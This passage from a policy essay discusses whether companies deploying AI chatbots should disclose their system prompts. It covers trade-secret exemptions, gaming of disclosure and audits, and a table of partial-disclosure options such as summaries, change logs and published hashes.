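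Companies also want to protect their trade secrets. This matters more to a small deployer, whose product may be little more than a good prompt on someone else's model, than to a company that trained its own model. The June draft of the GSA clause exempted contractors' trade secrets from disclosure, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Such an exemption could defeat the purpose of disclosure if companies applied it to whole prompts. The executive order lists the prompt among the things a vendor may disclose, but tells OMB to avoid requiring disclosure of model weights (another name for parameters).

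Disclosure can also invite gaming. If sellers learn that a shopping chatbot is instructed to favour products with more than 500 reviews, they will have a reason to buy reviews. Companies can game an audit too, by tuning a prompt to pass the published test cases. Auditors can largely avoid this by publishing their criteria and a few example cases, while keeping the rest private and replacing them regularly.

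A disclosure rule might also push companies to hide their preferences elsewhere. A developer that had to publish an instruction to favour its own products could instead train the model to favour them, and the preference would not appear in the prompt. Auditors therefore need to test the model's behaviour even when they have the full prompt.

A company has several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

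| Option | What an outsider learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The purpose of the instructions | The company chooses what to leave out |
| Change log | When the prompt changed, why, and which tests the company reran | Vague entries reveal little |
| Delayed publication | The full text, some months later | Too late for users the prompt has already affected |
| Published hash | Whether the text an auditor receives matches an earlier version | Reveals nothing about the content |
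| Confidential access | Whatever the auditor reports | The public has to trust the auditor |

A company could release a summary and a change log with every edit to its system prompt, since both take little effort to write. They would be far more credible if an auditor with confidential access checked them against the full prompt.

The case for secrecy is weakest for instructions that serve the company at the user's expense. Publishing the exact pattern a security filter looks for could help an attacker, but telling customers that a chain's chatbot favours the chain's own brand would not, and customers need to know this before they decide what to buy. They are also more likely to see a short notice beside the recommendation than a 25,000-word prompt on another page.
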